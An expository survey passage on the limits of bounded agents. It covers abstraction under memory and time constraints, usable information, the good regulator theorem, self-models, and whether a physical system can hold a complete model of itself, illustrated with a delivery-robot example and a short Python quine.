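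These results concern how much information an agent uses more than how much it can store. The agent's beliefs about every possible environment may take up far more memory than the actions it derives from them. Arumugam, Goodman and colleagues come closer to addressing the storage problem by compressing the environment. Their agent tries to learn a simplified model whose action values are close to the true ones. Learning this model takes fewer bits than learning the true environment. However, the agent still uses a full set of beliefs to work out which simplified model to learn.

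Rosas (2026), in *Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion*, asks when a learning agent should make its abstraction finer. He proves that the largest error in the agent's estimates of value is at most

(learning error + abstraction error) / (1 − γ),

where γ is the discount factor. Learning error measures how far the agent is from having solved its simplified problem, and abstraction error measures how far the simplified problem differs from the real one. Suppose γ is 0.9, the learning error is 0.01 and the abstraction error is 0.2. The bound is then 2.1, and even perfect learning would reduce it only to 2.0. The agent has little more to gain from practice until it refines its abstraction.

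In this method, the agent first estimates how much state-action pairs differ from one another in reward and consequences. It fixes a maximum number of abstract states and actions and sets β, the weight on distortion, to a low value. It then searches for the abstraction that minimises the sum of the bits kept about states, the bits kept about actions, and β times the average distortion. It plans within this abstraction until its learning error falls to about the size of the distortion, then raises β and searches for a finer abstraction, starting from the current one. It repeats this planning and refinement until its estimates are good enough or it runs out of time or memory.

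Rosas tested the method on three standard problems. Four Rooms is a navigation task. In Taxi, the agent collects and delivers a passenger, and in DoorKey, it must fetch a key to open a door. The table gives the fraction of state-action pairs that remained, in effect, when the agent first achieved the best possible reward. For comparison, it also gives the fraction left by an exact method that merges only pairs with equivalent rewards and consequences.

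| Task | State-action pairs | Left by exact merging | Left by the adaptive method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Rooms | 1,664 | 95% | 32% |
| Taxi | 3,006 | 33% | 16% |
| DoorKey | 1,165 | 20% | 13% |

The adaptive method can discard more because it allows errors about value that don't change the best action. The kind of detail needed also varies by task. In Four Rooms most of the saving came from merging states, while in Taxi it came mainly from merging actions, since picking up and dropping off a passenger matter only in a few places. But these problems are small enough to store in full, and the method compares all the pairs before it merges any. The experiments therefore show how much detail the tasks contain, but not that an agent too small to hold the whole task could find the right abstraction.

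### Information an agent has no time to extract

Even a robot with enough memory to record everything it observed would need abstractions, because it has limited time to turn its records into a decision. Ordinary mutual information does not reflect this limit. For example, if a robot stores a message encrypted with a key weak enough to be found by exhaustive search, its memory determines the contents of the message, but a robot with one second to act may be unable to decrypt it in time.

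*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) defines how much information an agent with limited computation can use. Let V be a set of prediction rules that the agent can run. Let H_V(Y|X) be the lowest average uncertainty about Y, in bits, that any rule in V can achieve after reading X, and let H_V(Y) be the lowest without X. The usable information that X provides about Y is the difference, H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|X). If V contains every possible rule, this equals the mutual information between X and Y.

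For example, suppose a door is unlocked when exactly one of two switches is up, and each switch is equally likely to be up or down. Together, the two positions determine whether the door is locked, so they carry one bit of mutual information about it. Suppose also that the robot has time to read only one stored bit before it acts. Whichever switch position it reads, the door is still equally likely to be locked or unlocked, so the usable information is zero. If the robot had already worked out whether exactly one switch was up and stored the answer as a single bit, the usable information would be one bit.

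Calculation can therefore increase usable information, although it can never increase mutual information. This gives an agent a reason to abstract besides saving space. The stored result in the example contains less information than the two switch positions, because the robot can't recover them from it, but it is more useful when the robot has little time to calculate.

Finzi and colleagues (2026) apply a similar idea to what an agent can learn. Among programs that run within a given time limit, they look for the one that gives the shortest total description of some data, counting both the program's length and the bits needed to record whatever it fails to predict. They call the program's length the epiplexity of the data, which measures the structure that a time-limited agent could learn. The remaining bits are the time-bounded entropy, which measures what the agent has to treat as noise.

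A short program can produce all the output of a good pseudorandom number generator, for example, so an agent with unlimited time could describe that output briefly. If standard assumptions in cryptography hold, an agent with limited time can't distinguish it from coin tosses. For that agent, the output has high time-bounded entropy and almost no epiplexity, so there is nothing in it worth learning. If a lock used such a generator to change its code, the robot would do best to record that the code is unpredictable and ask someone for the current one.

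### Objections to the argument

The 1,000 doors in the example were as hard to compress as possible. Real doors are more predictable, and a regular world might fit into a small memory without any loss. Suppose each door is independently shut 99 per cent of the time. Their joint entropy is then about 81 bits instead of 1,000, and a robot with 100 bits could usually record the exact position of every door by listing the few that are open. The second premise therefore has to be about the agent's uncertainty over the things that matter to it, not just the number of possible states.

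Rosas's results give this objection some support. He simulated a ring of N computers in which a machine is more likely to fail when its neighbours are down, and an agent can restart one machine at a time. The ring has 2^N states, so each extra machine doubles the number. Yet as the ring grew, the agent needed a smaller fraction of the detail to get 99 per cent of the best reward. Its abstract states mostly reflected how many machines were down and whether the failed machines were next to each other.

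Stephen Wolfram's *What If We Had Bigger Brains?* connects abstraction with "pockets of reducibility", parts of the world whose behaviour has a shorter description than the full step-by-step process. On this view, regularity makes good abstractions possible. But an agent can avoid lossy abstractions only if everything relevant fits into its memory after compression. That is plausible for the doors in a building, and much less so for the intentions of everyone inside.

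An agent might also store laws instead of states, as a chess player learns the rules rather than every position, but it would still need memory for the current state, because it can't predict what will happen from the laws alone. Even if it knew how the world began, it would need memory to simulate the world up to the present. Learning the laws is also demanding. Arumugam and colleagues note that an agent would need to master the laws of motion almost perfectly to learn exactly how a physical system responds to its actions.

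Finzi and colleagues add that a time-limited agent may have to learn more than the laws. An agent that can't run a simple rule for enough steps has to predict the rule's results some other way, for instance by learning which patterns tend to form and how they move. A chess player does this when she learns to recognise a weak king position.

A third way out is to leave the information where it is. The robot doesn't need to remember whether a door is open if it can look when it gets there, and it can write notes for anything it can't look up. This can greatly reduce the memory an agent needs, and it is a good objection to the idea that an agent must carry a detailed model of its surroundings. But it moves much of the shortage from storage to observation and time, because the robot has to observe a door before it can act on the door's position. If checking a door takes ten seconds, checking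 1,000 takes nearly three hours, and some of them will have moved by then. The robot also needs a rough map of the building to know where to look, and it can't observe tomorrow's lift queue.

The last objection is that memory is getting cheaper, so an agent that must abstract today might not have to in future. Khurram Javed and Richard Sutton's big world hypothesis is a reply to this. Lecture slides from the University of Edinburgh quote their claim that in many decision problems "the agent is orders of magnitude smaller than the environment". In a talk summarised by Amii, a Canadian research institute, Javed added that in such problems the agent lacks the capacity to represent the best policy, even with unlimited data.

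Extra memory helps only if the world's complexity grows more slowly. *Learning in a Small/Big World* (2020) proves a version of this for a decision-maker whose memory grows along with the complexity of its world. If memory grows faster than complexity, the lowest achievable loss tends to zero. If memory grows at the same pace or more slowly, the loss does not vanish, and under a further assumption it eventually rises even as the agent gains memory.

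In Sequoia Capital's interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton gives a reason to expect the world's complexity to grow along with agents' capacity. The world contains many other agents, and what goes on in their minds matters to us. Suppose 20 robots share a building and each has n bits of memory. To record the state of all the others, a robot would need 19n bits, which is 19 times its own memory however large n is. The argument is weaker if the robots are nearly identical or if a robot needs to know only where the others are going. It also doesn't apply to some small worlds, such as noughts and crosses, where a modern computer can store the best move for every position and no future opponent will change those moves. The hypothesis is about many problems, not all, so one has to check whether it holds for a given task.

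*The Need for a Big World Simulator* (2024) describes how a complex world appears non-stationary to an agent with limited capacity. The world may seem to keep changing even if its laws are fixed. For example, a robot with no room to record the day of the week would find that a building's routine changed every Saturday and changed back every Monday. Sutton concludes that such an agent should never stop learning, because it can't hold a good approximation of the whole world. It can hold one that suits the part of the world it is in, and replace that approximation when it moves on.

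## What a self-model is and when an agent needs one

Like the building it works in, a delivery robot changes. Its battery drains, its wheels wear and its motor heats up, and each of these affects which jobs it can finish. A self-model is a part of an agent's state that represents the agent's own states, processes or dispositions, and the agent uses it in prediction or choice. Like any abstraction, it lets the agent answer some queries and not others. A robot that stores its remaining charge and the charge it uses per corridor can use these to work out whether it will get back from the fifth floor, but not why its camera is blurred.

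*Agentic Cognitive Depth* (2026), which proposes criteria for evaluating agents built on language models, treats the self-model as one of seven components of an agent's world-model. The self-model covers the agent's capabilities, the limits of its knowledge and its uncertainty. The paper rates this component as fragmentary in current language-model agents, which have little more than confidence about single steps. It suggests that developers could write the self-model as an explicit register of capabilities.

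### Signals, self-reference and consciousness

Suppose a robot has a battery gauge wired to a switch that sends it to its charger whenever the charge drops below 20 per cent. The switch carries information about the robot and affects what it does, but the robot can use that information only to trigger recharging. It can't work out whether it has time for a short delivery first, or whether the charge will last if the lift is out of order. A robot with a self-model could combine its charge level with other facts to predict the result of an action it hasn't yet taken. The difference is a matter of degree, since a robot with dozens of such switches for different floors and loads would come closer to having a self-model.

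Self-reference alone is not enough for a self-model. "This sentence has five words" describes itself correctly, and some short programs print their own code exactly, but nothing in either one uses the description to predict or choose anything. An agent can also store facts about itself that are not part of a self-model. Suppose a robot is Unit 7 and holds an accurate file on the speed and battery of "Unit 7", but plans its routes from the factory's average figures. The file becomes part of its self-model only when the robot starts planning with it.

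Having a self-model does not show that an agent is conscious. A robot that plans with a table of its past success rates has a self-model, but the table gives us no reason to think that the robot feels anything. Some theories do connect self-models to consciousness. For example, attention schema theory traces people's belief that they are conscious to a simplified model of their own attention.

### The good regulator theorem

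The best-known argument that competent agents need models of any kind is Conant and Ashby's *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* (1970). A regulator is anything that acts to keep an outcome steady despite disturbances, such as a heater in the parcel room. Let S be the state of the system (here, the weather), R the regulator's action, and Z the outcome that S and R jointly determine (here, the room's temperature). Conant and Ashby call a regulator optimal if it minimizes the entropy of the outcome, H(Z).

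Their proof starts with a regulator that sometimes takes one action and sometimes another in the same state of the system, with different outcomes. If it took the action with the more common outcome more often, the distribution of outcomes would be more uneven and its entropy lower, so the regulator was not optimal. Suppose the weather is always mild, and the heater runs on low three quarters of the time, which leaves the room at 20 degrees, and on high the rest of the time, which leaves it at 23. The entropy of the temperature is about 0.81 bits, and would fall to zero if the heater always ran on low.

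An optimal regulator therefore produces only one outcome in each state of the system. It may still alternate between actions that have the same effect, but the simplest optimal regulator always takes the same action in a given state. Its action is then a function of the system's state, R = h(S), which is all Conant and Ashby mean by calling it a model of the system. They accepted that some optimal regulators are not models, but considered these unnecessarily complex. They concluded that designers of regulators have to build models, and that a brain must model its environment to the extent that it regulates successfully and efficiently.

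But a function can be trivial. If low were the best setting in all weather, a heater stuck on low would count as a model of the weather while containing no information about it. John Wentworth's *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021) adds that the proof lets the regulator see the system's state directly, so a device that copies its input to its output also counts. Thobani (2024), in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, argues that because the definition is so permissive, the theorem provides no evidence that optimal agents need internal models. Minimum entropy also rewards any steady outcome, good or bad, so a heater that kept the room at exactly 40 degrees would be a perfect regulator. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* extends the result to partly random outcomes but still allows trivial models.

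Wentworth gives conditions under which a regulator must contain a model. The regulator receives some information, stores a summary of it, and only later learns which problem it has to solve. It must choose optimally and keep its summary as small as possible. The later problems must also vary enough that any two different beliefs about the system would call for different choices in at least one of them. Under these conditions, the summary must encode exactly the probabilities of the system's states given the earlier information. The robot that had to fill its memory before learning which doors mattered was in a similar position. An agent needs a model here because it has to prepare for many possible questions with little storage. However, few real agents choose optimally, and even fewer store only the minimum.

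Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents*, drop these requirements. They treat the agent and its environment as one system and mark some of its joint states as good. The agent regulates successfully if there is a set of good joint states that the system never leaves once inside. For each internal state of the agent, an observer can list the environment states that occur alongside it in this set, and treat the list as what the agent believes. They prove that these lists change consistently, meaning that after each action and observation, the new list includes every environment state that the old one left possible.

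An observer can therefore interpret every good regulator as having a model, but the model may be trivial. A doorstop, for example, has only one internal state, so its "beliefs" never change. The model is also still a model of the environment when the good states concern the agent's own condition, such as its body temperature, so the theorem does not require an animal to represent itself in order to regulate itself.

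### From competence to world-models

Selection theorems derive features of an agent's internal structure from how well it performs. Richens and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, reject the good regulator theorem as a foundation. On their reading, it shows only that an agent that minimises entropy must have a deterministic policy, meaning that it always picks the same action in the same situation. They instead assume that an agent is competent at a wide range of goals, because competence can be measured, and show that an observer can then recover an approximate model of the environment from the agent's choices. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, reaches similar conclusions from weaker assumptions. The agent has to do well only on average, may choose at random, and need not observe everything.

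Nayebi's proofs rest on a lemma about betting. An agent chooses between two actions, L and R, with chances of success u_L and u_R. Let w be the probability that it chooses the worse one. Its overall chance of success is

V = (1 − w) × max(u_L, u_R) + w × min(u_L, u_R).

An agent that always chose the better action would succeed with probability V\* = max(u_L, u_R). Normalised regret is the fraction of this that the agent loses, δ = 1 − V/V\*. Since V is lower than V\* by w × |u_L − u_R|, dividing by V\* gives

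δ = w × |u_L − u_R| / max(u_L, u_R).

So regret is the probability of the wrong choice times the relative gap in success. If the chances of success are 0.8 and 0.2, the relative gap is 0.6/0.8 = 0.75, and a regret of 0.075 means that the agent chooses wrongly 10 per cent of the time. Its overall chance of success is then 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74, which is 7.5 per cent less than 0.8. When the gap is small, low regret is little evidence that the agent chooses well. With chances of 0.51 and 0.49, an agent that always chose wrongly would have a regret of only about 0.04.

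Nayebi applies the lemma to bets about the environment. Suppose a door opens on 70 per cent of a robot's pushes. Before making ten pushes, the robot must bet on whether more than k of them will open the door. The best policy is to bet on "more than k" for k from 0 to 6, and on "at most k" from 7 upwards. An observer can estimate the door's probability of opening from these bets by counting the values of k for which the robot bets on "more than k", subtracting one half, and dividing by the number of pushes. This gives 6.5/10 = 0.65, or 0.695 with 100 pushes. An agent with low average regret on many such bets therefore has a fairly accurate model of the environment implicit in its choices.

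With a single push, the bets show only whether the door is more likely to open than not. Nayebi connects this to the weakness of the good regulator theorem, since a fixed response can be enough for immediate control but fail for goals that take many steps.

An agent that can't observe everything also needs memory. Suppose two equally common histories end with the same observation, but L succeeds with probability 0.8 after one and 0.2 after the other, and these probabilities are reversed for R. An agent whose memory merges the histories must bet on L with the same probability after both. Whatever that probability is, its chances of choosing wrongly in the two cases add up to 1, so its average regret is 0.75/2 = 0.375. An agent with lower regret must distinguish the histories in its memory.

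### Bets on one's own competence

The lemma holds for any choice between two actions, including a choice between attempting a job and asking for help. However, Nayebi does not apply it to an agent's knowledge of its own competence, and none of these results is specifically about self-models.

Suppose the robot has to get parcels up a ramp, and can either try to do it itself or call a porter, who is available half of the time. Its attempts succeed 80 per cent of the time when its motor is cool and 20 per cent when it is hot, and each condition holds half of the time. The robot should try when the motor is cool and call when it is hot. The relative gap between the two options is 0.3/0.8 = 0.375 when the motor is cool and 0.3/0.5 = 0.6 when it is hot. If the robot can't tell the conditions apart, its best policy is to call the porter every time, for an average regret of 0.1875. If we measure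 an average regret of only 0.03, the robot must be calling at most 16 per cent of the time when the motor is cool and trying at most 10 per cent of the time when it is hot. Its choices must therefore depend on something that distinguishes the two conditions.

That something could be a thermal switch, so it need not be a self-model. The case for a self-model becomes stronger as the choices become more varied. Suppose the porter's chance of being available changes daily and the robot knows it. The robot then has to compare its own chance of success with a different number every day, which a switch with one setting can't do. Nayebi analyses bets like this, in which an agent chooses between a test and a lottery with known odds. A single bet shows only which option the agent prefers, but bets against many different odds show what probability it acts on. If the robot tries whenever the porter's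 chance is below 0.8 and calls whenever it is above, it is acting on an estimate of 0.8 for its own success.

Even this estimate may reflect the ramp as much as the robot. "I often fail on this ramp" and "this ramp is steep" lead to the same choices as long as one robot uses one ramp, but not when the robot meets a new ramp or has to decide whether it or another robot should take the parcel.

Success rates also don't show what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. Suppose a robot can try to get a parcel up a ramp by itself or call a porter, and each option works half of the time. The two options might work on the same occasions or on opposite ones, and the rates would be the same either way. A robot that called the porter and got the parcel up the ramp therefore can't infer from the rates alone whether it would have managed by itself. Nayebi shows that an exact model of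 what follows from each action does not in general answer such counterfactual questions.

What an agent must keep track of also depends on its goals. Nayebi acknowledges that no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must draw distinctions that never matter to its goals. If the robot isn't allowed to ask for help, it has to attempt every job, so noticing that its motor is hot won't improve its results. But Nayebi proves that a low-regret agent's memory must keep track of a lasting condition that reverses the best bet. The paper compares how such memory works with how emotions and bodily drives affect an animal's behaviour across many tasks, but it does not claim that the agents are conscious.

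### Judging one's own improvements

An agent that can change itself has the harder task of judging whether a change is worth making. Suppose the robot could spend an hour at a workshop getting a faster processor. To predict exactly how it would behave afterwards, it would have to run the faster processor's calculations on its current, slower one, delaying its deliveries. In *Self-Modeling Agents Evolving in Our Finite Universe*, Bill Hibbard proposes that the agent learn the value of such changes from its own history.

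The agent receives a utility between 0 and 1 at each step. For every past action, it adds up the utilities that followed, giving later ones less weight, and adjusts the total for the length of the record. It inserts these totals into its history as if they were observations, then searches for the program that best accounts for this expanded history, favouring short programs. It uses that program to predict the value of each available action, including upgrades, and takes the one with the highest value. It doesn't plan further ahead, so it doesn't have to assume what form it will have in the future. Self-AIXI, a variant of AIXI, also learns to predict its own behaviour from experience.

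Hibbard illustrates the idea with chess. Ferreira found an approximate relationship between a chess program's search depth and its rating, which makes it possible to predict an improved program's strength before anyone builds it. This self-model is very coarse, since it relates search depth to strength without reproducing any of the improved program's calculations.

*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2015) argues that the proposal is not circular, even though the agent's modelling is one of the processes it has to model, because an agent with a limited history and limited resources learns only approximate models of its environment and itself. An approximate model can leave out most of the agent, including most of the model itself. Defining utility in terms of the agent's model would create a separate circularity, because the utility totals and the model would then depend on each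 other. Hibbard avoids this by calculating utility with a model from an earlier step.

The book describes another use for a self-model. In matching pennies, one player wins if their coins match and the other wins if they differ, so a player whose opponent can predict its choices will keep losing. An agent that models its own results could learn that its deliberate choices do badly and switch to random ones.

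Finding the best model takes resources that grow exponentially with the length of the history, so any real version of this agent would have to approximate, as Hibbard says. It would also have trouble predicting the effects of unprecedented upgrades. A robot that has always had the same processor has no record of what happens when it gets a faster one, so it would have to extrapolate from smaller changes in speed, such as days when other programs slowed it down.

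*Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement* (Nivel, Thórisson and colleagues, 2013) makes self-modelling a design requirement for similar reasons. The system it describes has to predict its own reactions and whether they will succeed, and to move computing time to its most urgent goals when resources run short. To do this, it must receive information about some of its own operations as well as about the outside world. This is a weaker claim than a selection theorem, because an engineer can have good reasons to require a feature that another competent agent lacks.

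### Selves at several levels of abstraction

In *No Selves, No Consciousness*, Bennett (2026) argues that scarce resources push an agent to represent itself at several levels of abstraction. An agent doesn't know what constraints the future will bring, so Bennett argues that it should prefer the weakest rule that fits its experience, meaning the one compatible with the most possible continuations. Bennett holds that an agent with limited resources that follows this principle will come to represent itself, and then how others see it.

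The first-order self distinguishes what the agent did from what it only observed. If the robot finds a door open, it needs to know whether its push opened the door before it can learn that pushing works. Bennett defines this self as the weakest statement that is part of every episode in which the agent intervened and no episode in which it only observed. The second-order self is the agent's representation of how an audience represents it, which Bennett considers necessary for reports that the audience will understand correctly. The third-order self adds another level of this mutual representation, and Bennett connects it with promises that bind the agent's future self.

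Bennett supports each level with a theorem about a task:

- If an agent can do better by treating its own interventions differently from otherwise identical events that it only observed, its internal state must record which is which.
- Suppose a speaker has to send one bit to a listener who is equally likely to take signals literally or to reverse them. A speaker that can't adapt to the listener succeeds at most half of the time, while one that sends a test signal and adapts to the response can succeed every time.
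- Suppose another player has to decide whether to trust an agent that could profit from exploiting that trust. In the theorem's game, trust never arises in equilibrium if the agent can't bind itself. If it can give up the option of exploitation at a low enough cost, there is an equilibrium in which it does so and the other player trusts it.

In simulations of a harder version of the signalling task, speakers that sent two well-chosen test signals succeeded about 93 per cent of the time, compared with 19 per cent for speakers that assumed the listener was the one they had trained with.

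These results are better evidence for the abilities than for the hierarchy of selves. A device could play the communication game perfectly by storing one bit and reversing its signals whenever the test came back reversed. Bennett counts this as a second-order self, but it is closer to the battery switch than to a representation of how a listener sees the agent. Similarly, a time lock on a safe holds its owner to an earlier decision without representing anyone.

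The three theorems also assume tasks that reward each ability, and none of them limits memory or computing time. The link with scarce resources therefore depends on the preference for weak rules. Bennett's proof that this preference is optimal assumes that all possible extensions of a task are equally likely. In simulations where they were not equally likely, the weakest rule still performed better than the shortest, with an average loss of about 0.2 bits compared with 7.3. But these simulations compared rules within a given set of abstractions, so they did not test whether an agent would develop several levels by itself. Scarce memory could even be a reason to have fewer levels, since each one takes up space.

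Bennett considers the three levels necessary for human-like consciousness, but notes that the theorems do not give sufficient conditions for subjective experience. An agent could therefore have all three levels without being conscious.

### Acting well by reflex

Many agents do well with little sign of any model. Virgo and colleagues mention Braitenberg vehicles, simple machines whose sensors drive their motors directly. If a vehicle has a light sensor on each side, and each makes the opposite wheel turn faster, it will steer towards a lamp without any record of where the lamp is. Virgo and colleagues also cite controllers produced by simulated evolution. They argue that many such systems rely partly on the dynamics of their bodies and surroundings, so they have less to keep track of internally.

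One of Conant and Ashby's own examples fits this view. A centre in a cow's brain makes the animal generate more heat when its blood cools. Conant and Ashby consider this inferior regulation because the blood has to cool before the centre can respond. Normally, nerves in the skin detect cold air first, and the cow starts warming itself before its blood cools. The improvement comes from an earlier signal, and nothing in the example requires the cow to represent itself.

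A robot can often deal with its own limits in the same way. It could always try the ramp and call the porter if it stalls, rather than predict whether it can climb. If a failed attempt does no harm, this rule gets the parcel up the ramp 90 per cent of the time when the motor is cool and 60 per cent when it is hot, or 75 per cent overall. A robot that knew its motor's condition perfectly but had to choose between trying and calling would succeed only 65 per cent of the time. Trying first is better because the robot can still call the porter afterwards, and knowing its motor's condition would not improve on this rule.

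But if a failed attempt breaks the parcel, the same rule works only half the time, and the robot does better to check its motor before it chooses. A thermal switch is enough for that as long as the ramp, the loads and the porter's hours stay the same. When they vary in ways nobody anticipated, the robot has to estimate its chances of success for each new job, which requires a self-model.

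## Whether a system can hold a complete model of itself

A delivery robot that tracks its battery charge and success rates has a self-model that leaves out nearly everything else about it. If the self-model were complete, anyone who could read it could recover the robot's entire present state. Demski and Garrabrant hold that an embedded agent cannot have an exact model of itself. The usual reason given is that the model is only part of the agent, and a part is smaller than the whole.

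Suppose the robot's state consists of 1,000 bits, and 100 of them form its self-model. The self-model has 2^100 possible settings, while the whole robot has 2^1,000 possible states. For each setting of the self-model, the other 900 bits can take 2^900 values. Nobody could tell from the self-model alone which of these 2^900 states the robot was in.

This count treats the self-model as independent of the rest of the robot, which can't be right if the self-model is any good. A useful self-model varies with what it represents. Let M be the state of a self-model with n bits, and let W be the state of the rest of the robot. Once we know M, the remaining uncertainty about W is

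H(W|M) = H(W) − I(W;M) ≥ H(W) − n,

because I(W;M) can be at most n. If the 900 other bits vary freely and the self-model records them as efficiently as possible, 800 bits of uncertainty remain.

The formula also implies that a self-model can be complete, with H(W|M) equal to zero, only if H(W) is at most n. The rest of the robot must therefore vary no more than the self-model can record. A robot could meet this condition by using 500 bits for its work and the other 500 as an exact copy of them. The copy would be a complete self-model although it is only half of the robot, because the two halves would always match, leaving the robot with 2^500 possible states instead of 2^1,000. Engineers do something similar when they run two processors in step and compare them to catch faults.

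The copy uses half of the memory, and it has to change at the same moment as the original. If copying takes one step, the copy shows the robot as it was one step ago, without its latest camera image. The size argument therefore depends on the premise that the rest of the agent holds more information than the self-model can. This is usually true of bounded agents, since a robot that is short of memory for doors and parcels has little reason to use half of it for a copy.

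### The map that shows itself

Another common argument is that a complete self-model would have to contain a model of itself, which would have to contain a model of that model, and so on without end. In 1899 the philosopher Josiah Royce illustrated this with a perfect map of England laid out on the ground in England. Because the map is part of England, it has to show itself, and the smaller map within it has to show a still smaller one. Royce thought this was logically consistent and used it as an example of an actual infinity.

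A finite agent has no room for an infinite series. If England were 600 kilometres long and the map 600 metres, the map on the map would be 60 centimetres long and the next one 0.6 millimetres. The sixth map would be smaller than an atom.

But the series arises only because the map represents itself with another drawing. In *Embedded Agency via Abstraction*, Wentworth suggests that a natural way for a map to represent a copy of itself is a data structure with a pointer to itself (an address where the reader can find it). The cartographer could write "this map, at a thousandth of its size" in place of the second drawing, and a reader could work out as many levels as she liked. The robot with the 500-bit copy avoids the regress for a similar reason. Anyone reading the copy already has it in front of them, so it doesn't need to include a description of itself.

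Even if the map uses a pointer to represent itself, it still has to show every hedge and roof in the rest of England on a patch of ground that is far too small. Wentworth allows that a territory might have enough symmetry for a perfect compressed map, but doubts that most real systems do. The regress is therefore not a separate obstacle for a finite agent. If the self-model has room for the rest of the agent, it can represent itself with a pointer, and if it doesn't, the size argument already rules out completeness.

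### A program that contains its own code

Programmers call a program that prints its own source code, without reading it from a file, a quine, after the philosopher W. V. Quine. The following program, in the language Python, reconstructs its own source code and then does something with it:

```
s = 's = %r\nt = s %% s\nprint(len(t))'
t = s % s
print(len(t))
```

The first line stores a template, s, which contains the text of the whole program except for a gap, written %r, where the template itself belongs. Inside the template, \n stands for a line break and %% for a single per cent sign. The second line fills the gap in s with s itself, in quotation marks, and stores the result as t. The program now holds all three lines of its own text in t, character for character. The third line prints the number of characters in t, which is 63.

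The program avoids a regress by using the template both as the text around the gap and as the text that fills it. The third line could search the code for errors or send it to another machine if the template were changed to match.

Stephen Kleene's recursion theorem shows that this does not depend on a quirk of Python. Suppose every program has a number, and let f be any computable rule that turns each program number into another. Kleene proved that some program n₀ behaves exactly like program f(n₀) on every input.

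Svozil (2016), in *Reflexive measurements, self-inspection and self-representation*, uses this to derive a program that outputs its own description. Let r(y) be the number of a program that ignores its input and outputs y. The rule r is computable, because a machine can easily write such a program for any given y. By the recursion theorem, some program n₀ behaves in the same way as program r(n₀). Program r(n₀) always outputs n₀, so program n₀ does too:

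φₙ₀(x) = n₀ for every input x.

One can reconstruct the program's code from this number. Svozil concludes that any deterministic system able to run arbitrary programs can contain a complete theory of itself. He adds that such a theory would not let the system predict everything it will do, and that there is no general method for inferring a system's rules from observations. A robot's code could include a full description of that code, but a programmer might need to put the description there.

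### Code, memory and access

Quines show that a program can contain a full description of itself. This is consistent with the size argument because the text of the program above is highly redundant. Its template has only 31 characters once Python has read it, and the second line generates all 63 characters of the program from them. If the program also contained 900 random bits of data, no 100-bit part of it could reproduce them.

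A program's code is also different from its state while it runs. The text in t stays the same from the second line until after the program has printed its answer, and it does not record which line the computer has reached or where in memory t is stored. Two delivery robots could run identical code, each storing a full description of it, and differ in everything they had learned about their buildings. A robot trying to explain why it turned left this morning would probably need to look at what it had learned, since its code would be the same whichever way it had turned.

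A robot may be able to read that part of its memory too. A ten-bit address can identify any of 1,000 bits, since 2^10 = 1,024, so the robot can look up any bit of its state and, given time, every bit. It can also keep a running summary, such as how many bits have been 1 so far, which takes another ten bits. But it can't store copies of all 1,000 bits at once if the bits vary freely and it has room for only 100.

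The readings also come from different moments. By the time the robot reaches the last bit, the first may have changed, and the address it reads from changes at every step. The robot could keep most of the readings consistent by pausing its other processes while it reads, but it still would not have room to store them all.

Alternatively, the robot could save its state to a computer in the parcel room and study the copy later. The copy could be exact, but it would describe the robot as it was before it began to study the copy. The copy would also be outside the robot, so it would not be a self-model. If we counted the computer as part of the robot, a complete self-model would have to cover the computer as well.

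### Breuer's theorem

Physicists have studied a version of the size argument in which an observer tries to measure a system that includes the observer. Breuer (1995), in *The Impossibility of Accurate State Self-Measurements*, showed that no observer can distinguish all the present states of such a system. The result holds for both classical and quantum systems, whether they change deterministically or at random.

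Mayburov (2004), in *Information Systems Self-description and Quantum Measurement Problem*, explains the result using a function that assigns a state of the observer to each state of the whole system. Anything the observer learns must change its own state, so if two states of the whole leave the observer in the same state, it can't tell them apart. Such pairs must exist because the observer has fewer degrees of freedom, or independently variable quantities, than the whole. According to *Quantum Information and Wave function Collapse* (2008), any nontrivial combination of an observer and another system has at least one such pair.

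This reasoning requires only that something outside the observer can vary while the observer's state stays the same. The observer's memory need not be finite, so the reasoning covers classical systems with continuous quantities, which have infinitely many states and can't be compared simply by counting states.

The theorem is also weaker than it may sound, since a single indistinguishable pair of states is enough to make it true. If the observer is the robot's memory and the system is the whole robot, the theorem would hold even if the memory registered everything about the robot except the difference between two positions of a loose screw.

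The limit also depends on who is observing. A technician with enough memory on her laptop could record all 1,000 bits of the robot's state, but that would not give her a complete record of the laptop. *Undecidable classical properties of observers* makes a similar point about accuracy, that an observer can't establish by observation that its own observation was perfect. Another observer might be able to check it, but would face the same problem with its own observations.

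Breuer also shows that observers can't measure the quantum correlations between themselves and an outside system. Mayburov points out that Breuer's theorem does not determine how to calculate the observer's state from the state of the whole, so Breuer had to propose a rule for this. Svozil adds that measuring a component means interacting with it, which generally changes it. In classical physics one can make this disturbance as small as one likes, for example by coupling a very light measuring device to a very heavy object. Quantum physics sets a lower limit, because the device and the object must exchange at least one quantum. This limit hardly affects a robot reading its own memory, since engineers design digital memory so that a stored bit keeps its value when a processor reads it.

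*The Measurement Problem Is the "Measurement" Problem* (2018) challenges one of Breuer's premises. Breuer replaces each statement about a system with the set of states in which it is true, and assumes that a physical theory can express observation in its own formal language. The paper gives reason to doubt that any formal language can capture all of an observer's account of her experience, because the meaning of her words depends on how people use them. This is a reasonable objection to using the theorem to set limits on what a person can know. But it does not affect the size argument, which concerns only whether one can recover an agent's state from part of it.

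Mayburov reports that people often see the incompleteness of self-description as an analogue of Gödel's theorem. Szangolies (2018) explores such analogies in *Epistemic Horizons and the Foundations of Quantum Mechanics*, but stresses that Gödel's theorem itself applies to formal systems that can express enough arithmetic, not to physical systems. The size argument does not require arithmetic and applies even to a three-bit device in which one bit represents the other two.

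### Black boxes and the theorem of Fields, Glazebrook and Levin

In *Principled Limitations on Self-Representation for Generic Physical Systems*, Fields, Glazebrook and Levin (2024) argue that no finite physical system can use its own measurements to work out what it is able to measure. This is a much stronger claim than Breuer's.

They start with a system and its environment, and a boundary that only a limited number of bits can cross. To get meaningful information from these bits, the system needs a standard of comparison, as someone measuring a table needs a metre rule. The system must implement this standard physically, and Fields and colleagues call the result a quantum reference frame. We can think of it as a measuring process that has a certain number of components, reads a certain number of bits and produces an output for each possible input. Their main theorem has four clauses:

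- A system can't use a measuring process to determine how many components that process has, how many bits it reads, or its complete input–output function.
- The system can't use the process to determine these things about any of its other measuring processes either.
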